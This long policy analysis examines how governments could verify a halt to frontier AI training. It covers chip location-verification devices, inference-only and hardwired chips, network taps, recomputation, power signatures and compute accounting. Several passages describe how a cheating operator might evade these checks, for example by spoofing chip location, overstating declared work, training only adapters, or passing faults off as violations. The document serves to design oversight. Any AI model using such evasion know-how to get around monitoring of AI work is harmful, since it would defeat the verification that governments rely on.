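The figures differ because they cover different amounts of work. "Under two years" leaves out production and installation. The estimate for the location-only version includes both, but that device does less. The main design takes longer because it needs the interlock and the encrypted links, and engineers have to make the combined system secure.

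The low ends of two of the report's ranges look too short beside its other figures. If even the location-only device needs at least a year of development and another year of production and fitting, a processor and enclosure could be ready in one year only if manufacturers started production before testing finished. For new chips, the report's estimates are at least two years to develop better security and more than a year for the new chips to become a large share of the world's computing power, which add up to more than three years. More realistic minimums are therefore two years for adding devices to existing chips and three for new chips.

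Other estimates are hard to compare with these. Scher and Thiergart quote an industry expert who told researchers at the Center for a New American Security that one feature of new chips, fast links that work only within a fixed group, could be at least two years away. Scher and Thiergart estimated three to five years. The optimists among the UN board's experts also said two years, but for a complete system, so their estimate does not support the industry expert's.

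### How quickly new chips replace old ones

If every new AI chip carries the device from a certain day, the computing power without it will stay at S, the world's stock on that day. If the total stock grows by a factor g each year, it will be S × g^t after t years. The share with the device will then be 1 − S ÷ (S × g^t), or 1 − g^(−t).

| Growth per year | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years to reach 98.5% |
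|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% | 10.4 |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% | 88% | 6.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% | 4.6 |

At 2.5-fold annual growth, close to the recent rate, matching the AI Futures Project's 98.5% would take about four and a half years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, it would take more than ten years.

The formula gives the share of computing power on chips with the device. The share of physical chips would be lower, because new chips are faster than old ones. The formula also assumes that owners keep all their old chips, but ordinary scrapping would raise the share only slightly. If owners scrapped 10% of their old chips each year while total computing power still grew 2.5-fold a year, the share after three years would be 95% instead of 94%.

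A large amount of unequipped hardware would also remain despite the high percentages. If engineers need two years to finish the device and the stock of chips keeps growing at its current rate, today's 50 million or so H100-equivalents will have become about 310 million, all without the device, when the first equipped chip goes on sale. A year later, 60% of the stock would be equipped, but the unequipped remainder would still be about six times today's entire stock.

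The share of chips with the device built in stops rising when chip production stops. If a halt closed the factories on its first day, before any chip carried the device, that share would stay at zero, and governments would have to add devices to existing chips or switch those chips off.

They could also keep the factories open and have owners trade old chips for equipped ones of the same total speed. By the estimates above, the industry added roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in the past year. At that rate it could replace the present stock in about 20 months without increasing the world's computing power. The exchange could begin only after engineers had finished the device, and until then the factories would have to either stand idle or make more chips that needed replacing.

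### Adding devices to chips already in use

Retrofitting existing AI chips avoids the wait for new ones, but technicians can retrofit only the chips that somebody has found, so they would miss any that aren't in the registry.

A retrofit would be a large industrial job, but probably a manageable one. If each enclosure held one eight-chip server, the typical size for H100s, the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would need about 2.5 million enclosures. Factories would have to make nearly 7,000 a day to finish in a year. A two-person team that fitted ten servers a day could finish 2,500 in a working year, so 1,000 teams could fit them all in that time. These assumptions are rough, and newer machines would need more than one enclosure design because their racks, cooling and power supplies differ.

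Governments could save time by starting with the newest chips. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the turnover formula implies that chips from the last two years make up 84% of it. Older chips do less computing per unit of electricity, so their owners would lose less by switching them off.

Leaving the remaining 16% of today's stock unmonitored would be a mistake, however. It amounts to about 8 million H100-equivalents. In principle, if one party could gather them and get them to work together, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two days.

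### What companies and lawmakers had done by December 2026

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, about a year after Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks would take two to four years. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is about half a percent of the 20 million.

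The location-tracking software collects information from servers and measures communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can then show US export officials which chips they have and where the chips are. According to a press report that Voltgrid News summarized, the software's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and a well-resourced opponent could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

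Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that it has not disclosed any penalties either. Adoption may still be quick, because sales depend on it. A manager at a server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that his firm would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips.

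Rival states would want evidence that a determined attacker cannot break such a tool. Lucid Computing's red-team tests on H100 servers are an early check on how well existing chips resist attack. A successful attack would seem to justify Scher and Thiergart's doubts about those chips. If the red team fails, that will be weaker evidence that the chips are secure, since a large state could spend far more time and money on the attack.

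The US Congress has moved close to requiring location checks on advanced chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that a House committee had extended the deadline to one year by March 2026.

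The chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company's announcement on November 30 makes his account easier to believe.

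*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defense act by November. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defense act every year for half a century. If the bill becomes law before the end of 2026 with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have to impose the bill's requirement by late 2027.

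Companies might be able to comply with the Chip Security Act without adding anything to their chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists timing checks as one accepted method, alongside regular on-site audits and certificates from American companies that control the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give an owner time to move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. The draft also limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so officials could not use that clause to require an enclosure that still needed years of research.

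The bill would not introduce operating licences either. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause the group quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring them, so a chipmaker could presumably still add one.

The committee's text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. China would most want to check those chips under a halt, and the US government would need a separate law or order to put devices on them.

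## Chips that can run AI models but not train them

Governance hardware restrains a chip that can still train AI models, so anyone who defeats it gets a working training chip. An inference-only chip would be poor at training even with every seal broken, because it would be designed without things that training needs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that such chips could not advance the frontier even if they were stolen or smuggled. He is one of the 26 researchers behind the "hardwired pause", a proposal that factories make only chips of this kind.

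### What training needs beyond inference

During inference, each layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights and passes the result to the next layer. The weights stay the same. Training begins with the same steps, and then the chips measure how wrong the answer was. They send that error back through the layers, multiplying it by each table with its rows and columns swapped. They also multiply the error by each layer's x to calculate how much to change each weight. Then they rewrite the weights and start again on new data.

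Nearly all of this is the same kind of multiplication as in inference. The two jobs differ much more in memory and communication.

A chip running a model has to store the model's weights, at one or two bytes each, and a record of the conversation so far. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store a more precise copy of the weight, its latest correction, and two running averages that guide later corrections. A model with 100 billion weights would fill the memory of two or three H100s for inference and 20 for training, not counting the intermediate results that training also has to store.

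Training also divides the work among thousands of processors that act together, while inference produces an answer one piece at a time and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, as AI Central's *Cerebras* explains. Groups of chips that train copies of the same model must exchange corrections after each step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, the corrections take up 200 gigabytes. A group that generates 10,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per second for customers sends out only about 40 kilobytes per second.

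Scher and Thiergart would use this difference by giving groups of 128 chips fast links inside the group but a very slow connection to the outside. If that connection carried one megabyte per second, customers' text would take up 4% of it, but a single exchange of corrections would take more than two days. They think engineers could build this with small changes to existing technology, provided that inspectors could enter the site and keep monitoring it. The limit will weaken as training methods that need less communication improve, and *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on these methods.

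### Designing a chip without those abilities

A designer could give the chip little memory, slow links, or very coarse arithmetic. A chip that stores each weight in four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding would erase the tiny corrections made in a training step.

An owner can get around some of these limits by keeping the precise numbers off the inference chip. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes training on phones. The NPU, a small processor for running AI models, handled the bulk of the model in four-bit or eight-bit form, and those weights never changed. The phone's ordinary processor stored and updated a much smaller set of extra weights, called an adapter. Training paused whenever the battery reached 40 °C. Nobody will build a frontier model this way, but the experiment shows that an inference chip can take part in training if the owner controls the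 rest of the machine.

Few chips sold for inference would suit a halt. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium can both run and train models, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and so can Cerebras's giant chips. The first phase of inference also resembles training. As AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes, a chip first reads the whole prompt in one burst of parallel arithmetic, then writes the answer token by token. Nvidia now pairs its ordinary AI chips, which do the reading, with chips from Groq, which do the writing. A ban on training-capable chips would require a new chip for reading, which is harder to make useless for training than a chip for writing.

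The most radical design builds the model into the chip. The startup Taalas has done this in its HC1 chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. The weights are permanently fixed in the circuits, so an owner can't load a different model. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, although nobody had published an independent test when AI Central's *Hardwired* appeared. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 of these chips.

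Even the HC1 isn't completely fixed, since it has some rewritable memory for adapters. A version for use during a halt would have to leave that memory out or accept only adapters that a regulator had signed. Without the memory, the owner would need a new chip to correct the model, a limitation that ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* stresses. If someone found a dangerous flaw in an approved model after factories had made a million copies, filters around the chips would be the only quick remedy.

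### The hardwired pause

Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published the hardwired pause as a working paper in early October 2026. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. While factories switched to inference-only chips, governments would register existing chips and check that nobody trained frontier models on them. Governments would phase out the old chips once factories were making the new ones in large numbers. The plan assumes that the United States and China would each want a pause if they could confirm that the other was pausing.

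Production is the easiest part to control because so few companies can do it. Members of the group point out in Mint that only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that it relies on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. The group proposes controlling sales of these machines, refined rare earths and the chips themselves. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of printing machine but still needs foreign parts. Some training-capable chips could go to "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites for openly declared research.

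The group relies on the scale of training to make cheating difficult. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. An evader would have to take over a similar number of chips and convince others for months that they were serving customers. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Krueger reports that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips, compared with 98.5% in the *AI 2040* scenario. The missing chips would amount to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 290 days to repeat Grok 4's training run. At 98.5%, the missing chips could do it in about 20 days.

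Fithian is optimistic because chips are expensive, so owners leave a paper trail in sales records and tax returns. That works for companies that bought their chips legally, but smuggled chips are harder to trace. China has so many smuggled chips that even if every other chip in the world were found, it would have to find more than 92% of the smuggled ones to reach 99.9% overall. Reaching that figure therefore depends on China seriously searching its own companies.

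### From the last old chip to the last replacement

Fithian conceded that the replacement chips would take time to produce. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developing inference-only chips would take one to four years. They gave the chips a "medium" rating, partly because they doubted the design would stop a determined state from using them for training. They also listed these chips among the tools whose development has to start early.

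Two years seems a reasonable working figure for developing and testing a chip that a hostile government has to trust. One year looks too short, since attackers can't test the finished chip until someone has made it. Design may have become quicker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* describes OpenAI's new inference chip, which engineers designed very quickly with a lot of help from AI. But OpenAI wanted an efficient chip, and nobody had to show that it couldn't train models.

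Mass production comes afterwards. If governments then exchanged old chips for new ones of equal speed at the industry's recent pace, replacing the whole stock would take 20 months.

| Development and testing | Half of today's 50 million replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year 10 months after the stop | 2 years 8 months |
| 2 years | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 8 months |
| 4 years | 4 years 10 months | 5 years 8 months |

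The table leaves out the months factories need to change over to a new design. But specialized chips might do more inference than general ones. If each replacement did the work of three old chips, the exchange would take about seven months instead of 20. Engineers could also start before the stop, and two years of early work would remove most of the wait.

If governments let factories keep making ordinary AI chips until the new design was ready, they would have six times as much training-capable hardware to watch and replace after two years, assuming the recent rate of growth continued.

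### The years in between

For the first two years, then, every AI chip in the world would still be able to train. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple stopgap rule that would require companies to spend all their compute on inference. Checking that they comply is harder. Fithian says that researchers have done a lot of work on tools for this, but that the tools will take some time to become solid. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets several technical standards that such checks might meet. Its author would want them to meet at least one before trusting them, and knows of no prototype that meets any.

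A hidden training run would need a lot of computing power, but only a small share of what the biggest fleets have. If Google secretly diverted 2% of the computing power it held at the end of 2025, it could repeat Grok 4's run in about five months. China as a whole would have had to divert about 5% of its computing power to do the same. A check that accounts for 90% of a company's computation would therefore miss a violation of the size that Fithian calls very hard to hide. Until better checks exist, governments could cut the links between groups of chips or switch off whole sites, which inspectors can confirm much more easily.

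Customers might notice little at first, as long as the data centers stayed on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that training and research compete with paying customers for the same chips, so stopping them would free chips for customers. If a company had been using half its compute for training and research, the compute available to customers would double. But if demand grew 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the chip stock has grown recently, it would use up the gain in about nine months, and customers would face shortages or higher prices for another 15 months before the first replacement chips arrived. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, already expects the company to be short of compute.

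Governments could ease the shortage by running old and new chips side by side for a while, though they would have to keep the training-capable ones longer. A pause should make model-specific chips more commercially attractive, because a model built into silicon would stay current for years. Companies now hesitate to make such chips because the model will be outdated within months. The owners of the few approved models would gain the most, and the group warns in Mint that they could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stepped in.

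### Whether the pause could last ten years

The group makes the length of the pause depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient, which has a large effect. For example, if algorithms improved, fewer chips would be needed each year to match the result of 100,000 chips running for five months, which is close to Fithian's minimum for Astra.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after 5 years | After 10 years |
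|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 410 | 2 |
| 2-fold | about 3,100 | about 100 |
| 1.5-fold | about 13,000 | about 1,700 |

Scher and Thiergart cite a past rate of threefold, and at that rate a ten-year pause looks hopeless. These numbers are for matching Astra, and an evader who wanted to go well beyond it would need several times as many chips. Progress would probably also slow, because researchers test new training methods by training models, and the pause would remove most of the hardware they need for that. But approved AI models could still help with theoretical research, and small experiments would be impossible to police.

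*Is a pause enforceable*, a post about a paper on catching hidden chips, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which a training run is too small to stop. Phasing out old chips would delay that point by leaving a cheat fewer places to train, but it would not affect chips that were never registered. In the two-year case, with threefold gains, Astra's training would need fewer than 2,000 chips by the time the last declared chip was replaced, and tens of thousands of undeclared chips might still exist.

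Inference-only chips have an advantage when the pause ends, because companies could not switch them to training. If factories had instead spent ten years making ordinary AI chips for inference, companies could use all of them for training on the day the rules lapsed, and AI could advance very suddenly.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Much recent AI progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model's weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference. If inference took 90% of the computation, a cheater could do it on legal inference-only chips and would need only a tenth as many hidden training chips for the rest.

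As Holliday describes the chips, manufacturers could set them up to run only approved models that had passed safety standards. This could prevent training, because each adjustment of the weights produces a slightly different model that would not be on the approved list, so the chips would not run it. A chip with built-in weights could not load the new model at all. This defense fails if the chip accepts unapproved adapters, because a cheater could then train only the adapter and leave the main model unchanged, as the engineers did on phones.

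A pause on training would not stop AI from becoming more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) questioned whether huge training runs would remain the main bottleneck for progress. Models can often do better by working longer on a problem, without any change to their weights. Cheap, fast inference chips would make that easier and let companies run many more copies of an approved model, including copies that do AI research.

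The plan also suits a world in which today's best models are safe enough to keep. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limiting training and limiting inference as separate abilities that a government may need, and notes that limits on training matter less once someone has trained a dangerous model. Regulators could refuse to approve such a model for the new chips, but every training-capable chip still in service during the phase-out could run it. They also couldn't rely on its owner to delete it, because, according to *The Closing Window*, nobody could verify the deletion.

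## Monitoring what data centers compute

Until factories have replaced the world's training-capable chips, a halt to training depends on knowing what those chips are computing. Shutting down every data center would ensure that none of them was training a model, but Scher and Thiergart point out that AI may by then support critical services and earn a lot of money. Most proposals therefore let data centers keep running existing models while outsiders check that nobody is training a new one.

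The simplest check would be to read everything on the machines, but no operator would agree to it because the files include model weights, training code and customers' private conversations. Scher and Thiergart think that if governments came to need this kind of verification, some of that information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

Arms control has solved a similar problem. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress describes an X-ray machine that scanned the rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. It measured a missile's diameter, which was enough to recognize a banned type, without revealing the secret parts of the design. No single instrument does this for a data center, so the proposals combine several.

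### Logs and fingerprints

Monitoring begins with a log, kept by the operator, of every job's model, chips, time, inputs and outputs. To protect secrets, the operator gives the verifier only a "hash" of each record, which is a short string computed from it. Changing one character of the record changes the whole string, and nobody can practically work out the record from its hash.

If the verifier later asks for a particular record, the operator has to produce the version that matches the fingerprint, so it can't rewrite the log after learning which entries the verifier wants to see.

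The log would take up little space. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in groups of eight, and each group writes 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each. A month of answers would come to about 1.3 petabytes, which fits on 65 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Customers' prompts would add to this, but Baker and colleagues also expect storage to cost little.

Fingerprints only prove that a record hasn't changed since the operator made it. An operator could write false records from the start, so the verifier also needs evidence from a source that the operator doesn't control.

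### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the traffic on a data cable. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted for criticism, proposes installing taps inside the operator's data center. Each tap would compute fingerprints of the passing traffic and send only those to the verifier, while the operator stored the traffic itself. The verifier would later pick periods at random, and the operator would have to load the traffic from those periods into a sealed computer room for analysis.

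The draft keeps the taps very simple, with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram. A rival's device inside a data center would be an obvious place to hide spying equipment, and engineers can examine a simple device more thoroughly.

A tap on the cable outside an H100 server records only the data that enters and leaves, so it misses what the server's eight chips exchange over fast internal links. Baker and colleagues say that tapping all the traffic between chips would require changes to network hardware that is proprietary or packaged together with the chips. Taps placed farther out could still support other checks. If the traffic is encrypted, the copied data is useless unless the operator shares the key.

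A large training run should be hard to miss even with distant taps, because groups of chips training one model together exchange far more data than groups answering customers in text.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

The log and the traffic show which answers left the data center. To check that the declared model produced them, the verifier can rerun some of the jobs on computers it trusts and compare the results, which is called recomputation. For inference, the verifier runs a random set of prompts through the declared model. For training, the operator regularly saves snapshots of the partly trained model, and the verifier repeats the training steps between two consecutive snapshots.

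The sample of jobs to rerun can be small. If a tenth of the declared jobs were false and every false job failed when rerun, 29 random checks would catch at least one false job 95% of the time, and 44 would catch one 99% of the time. The number of checks needed is the same whether the site ran a million jobs or a billion.

Checking inference takes much less computing than checking training. A prompt takes seconds to rerun. If a training run used 10,000 chips and saved a snapshot every hour, rerunning 44 of the one-hour segments between snapshots would take 440,000 chip-hours, or 18 days on 1,000 trusted chips. A training stop would therefore need a smaller trusted facility than a pace limit, which would let companies keep training.

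Rerunning an honest computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues think operators could control this with little overhead for inference. For training, they cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. The verifier still has to choose how large a difference to tolerate, and a stricter limit would produce more false accusations.

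An operator can also mislead the verifier with a job that reproduces perfectly, for example by declaring more computing than the job needed. Baker and colleagues list extra tests for this, such as looking for near-duplicate jobs and for code that does needless work. They warn that researchers have tested such defenses only in limited experiments and that a new kind of evasion could get past them.

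### Power and traffic patterns

Sensors outside the chips can record power use, temperature and the amount of traffic without accessing any data. Training tends to make thousands of chips work in step, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told Center for Humane Technology that early research could find indications in such signals of whether a cluster was training a model or running one.

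Scher and Thiergart doubt that these patterns alone would convince a rival, because a state could make its pattern less revealing if it accepted slower training. They suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are running an approved model and, at the same time, record their power use. Afterwards the verifier would watch only the power and compare it with the recording, which they call a signature.

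The operator would have to show its code to a person. Any change of model, software or chip could make the signature useless. Companies now change these constantly, but during a long halt approved models might stay the same for years, so signatures would probably last longer.

A signature on an answer doesn't show what the answer will be used for, so a cheater could generate reinforcement learning attempts at a monitored site and update the weights elsewhere. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* rejects checks that measure only the split between training and inference, and calls for evidence of each job. A sample of the prompts might reveal thousands of attempts at the same problem, a pattern unlikely to come from customers.

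### Slow connections between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing AI chips into groups of 128, with slow connections outside each group. This would make large training runs impractical on ordinary AI chips, and it requires neither access to code nor new chips. Inspectors would check the network equipment, and cameras would show whether anyone had added a cable. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective options if countries need verification soon.

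Customers would notice the limits, because a connection fast enough for text may be too slow for images or video, and companies might have to drop some services. If a government tightened the limit as training methods improved, it would slow legitimate work further.

### A worked example of compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the computing a site could have done with the work its operator can explain. If the difference is small, the site could not also have done a forbidden training run.

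In this example, a verifier checks 30 days of activity at a site with 100,000 H100s. Electricity meters show how long the chips were running. The operator declares 9.07 × 10^25 FLOP of inference, and rerunning a sample of it supports the declaration. The verifier assumes that an efficient H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour.

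| Step | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips × 720 hours | 72 million |
| Chips switched off for repairs, according to the meters | 2 million |
| Time the chips were running | 70 million |
| Time needed for the declared work (9.07 × 10^25 ÷ 1.44 × 10^18) | 63 million |
| Unexplained | 7 million |

The 7 million unexplained hours are enough for about 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, the site would need more than four years to repeat Grok 4's training run. But 10^25 FLOP is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, so the accounts would be enough to verify a rule against the largest training runs, but not MIRI's ceiling.

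The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If the operator had secretly reached 50% of the rated speed, the declared work would have taken about 50 million hours, leaving nearly 20 million for other work. If the verifier guarded against this by assuming 50% for everyone, an honest operator that reached 40% would seem to be hiding 28% of its running time.

Baker and colleagues report that efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They suggest that the verifier estimate the best efficiency achievable in practice and help honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. Chips that serve customers often wait for data or the next question, so accounting for their computation may be hardest at the sites that keep running when training stops.

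Owners with many sites need much more precise accounts, because they could combine small amounts of unexplained time across sites. The table shows how much time could stay unexplained before an owner had enough to break a rule within one year, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| Owner's chips, in H100-equivalents | Unexplained share that would allow a run as large as Grok 4's | Unexplained share that would allow 10^24 FLOP |
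|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 0.08% |
| 1 million | 4% | 0.008% |
| 5 million (about Google's stock at the end of 2025) | 0.8% | 0.002% |

No proposed sensor is likely to account for 99.998% of a company's computing, and even 99.2% looks very demanding, given how uncertain efficiency is. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed threefold a year, the 0.8% allowance for unaccounted computing would shrink to under 0.1% in two years. Baker and colleagues therefore expect sensors and taps to be most useful early in an agreement, when the parties can tolerate larger errors.

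Slow connections would help here, since unexplained hours scattered among hundreds of separate groups are much harder to combine into one training run.

### Six layers of checks

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips, which could keep signed records of the chips' work, another uses network taps, and a third combines sensors with recomputation. The other three rely on whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

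Each complete layer would have to establish that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centers did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared data centers. A cheater will look for the weakest of these four checks, so if three would each catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth only half the time, the layer offers roughly a 50% chance of detection.

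Combining several layers of verification makes cheating harder, partly because tampering with equipment requires staff who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's paper on Gemini. These numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, although data centers will still need people to build and maintain them.

The layers would become available at different times. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation. Taps and sensors need research, but technicians can fit them to existing chips. Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed record, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to have flaws that cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

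Their summary gives no estimate of how many years the hardware layers would take. They recommend developing and piloting the tools, then having world-class attackers test them before mass production begins.

### How long the tools might take

In a report from Oxford's Martin School, Harack and colleagues set two conditions for a scheme that could be ready within a few years of serious effort. Engineers would have to build simple, single-purpose verification devices and install them in data centers, and the parties would need a mutually verified data center where they could check sensitive work without exposing it.

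| What the estimate covers | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that measure chips from outside | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Signatures of approved work | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Recomputation of declared work | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Rules on data-center computation as a whole | "A few years", and verifiable after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

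Teams could develop these tools at the same time, so the total time would be closer to the longest estimate than to the sum. Recomputation has the widest range of estimates and probably determines the total time. The two reports broadly agree, but Scher worked on both, so their estimates are not fully independent.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might cover secret military uses. An agreement that covered only commercial data centers might take less time to verify, as long as the two governments trusted each other not to train models in military ones.

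The draft on low-trust verification is more ambitious. Its design goal is a system that parties could deploy in weeks or months once the research is done, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor. At $30,000 per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s contains $3 billion worth of chips, so the 10% limit would allow up to $300 million for monitoring. By comparison, Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on FlexHEG, the add-on device that could also monitor chips.

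### From one rack to 100,000 chips

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no work. Interest has grown since then. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, sensors and related methods at an event held by the research group FAR.AI with the Center for AI Safety, according to the event summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). On July 28 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, Amodo reports.

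Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method that compares a model's outputs with those of a trusted copy. The firm is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory. Amodo's description of the project doesn't include measurements of how well the system works.

A successful pilot would show that taps can keep up with real traffic and that honestly reported work passes the check when somebody reruns it. It would also give a first idea of how often the system raises false alarms.

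That rate matters because the number of false alarms grows with the number of racks. If the rack holds 32 chips, a site with 100,000 chips has about 3,100 racks, and one false alarm per rack per year would mean eight or nine a day at the site. Even 100 days without a false alarm on the test rack would be weak evidence of a low rate, since the true rate could still be as high as 3% a day, or more than 90 false alarms a day across the site. A trial of 300 racks over the same period, also with no false alarms, could lower that limit to about one every three days.

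The verifier would have to work out whether each alarm came from cheating or faulty equipment. The draft warns that a cheating operator could blame a violation on a fault, and that a verifier who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The parties would have to decide in advance how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the operator must reveal at each step.

The system doesn't have to catch every violation. If a government ran a secret five-month training run with a 50% chance of discovery each month, the run would go undetected about 3% of the time. This assumes the monthly chances are independent, which is optimistic because a method of evasion that works one month will probably work the next.

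Other problems of scale don't appear in a single rack. A large site has several levels of network equipment, many customers and models, and chips that fail and need replacing. In its newer machines, Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack with fast internal links, and a tap outside the rack would miss that traffic. Installation looks easier, since ten teams would finish the 3,100 racks in about three months if each could equip five a day.

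A pilot run by a cooperative operator is also weak evidence that monitoring would work against a hostile one. Lucid Computing's red-team tests on H100 servers address that question, but they are a separate project, and nobody has yet shown a single system that both works at the scale of a large site and survives a determined attack.

### The data center both sides have to trust

Recomputation requires a data center that both the operator and the verifier trust to rerun the samples. If the operator owned it, the verifier couldn't be sure that the results were genuine, and if the verifier owned it, the operator would have to hand over its model.

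Baker and colleagues would divide control between the verifier and the operator. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers inside. The operator would control the walls, exits and cables, and would let out only the results both had agreed on, such as a yes or no for each check.

This protects a model well. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. At 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day, getting the whole model out would take more than four million years. But those answers could also carry 125 characters of text a day, and an important technical secret might fit into a few sentences. The operator would therefore want to restrict the questions as well as the number of answers.

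Finding computers that the verifier trusts is harder. Results reproduce best on the type of chip that did the original work, so checking a Chinese company might mean using Huawei chips, which the American government would not trust. The verifier could convert the code to run on its own chips, or have those chips imitate the Chinese ones. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitation would multiply the cost by around 10,000, which limits it to very small tests.

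Private tests already exist on a smaller scale. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined using confidential computing. The partners could rely on commercial chips because they weren't defending themselves against each other's intelligence services.

The building itself shouldn't cause much delay, because a facility that only checks samples of inference might need just a few servers and could fit into an existing data center. Choosing a site may take longer. A neutral site would require both governments to send their companies' models abroad. A site in the operator's own country would put the verifier's machines within reach of that country's police.

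The facility is probably the slowest part because one country can't finish it alone. American engineers can build, attack and improve taps without asking China, but China won't trust a computer room until its own engineers have examined the design and had their objections answered. If that work began only when leaders agreed on a halt, even taps finished years earlier would have nowhere to send their samples. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order" and list them among the tools that need an early start.

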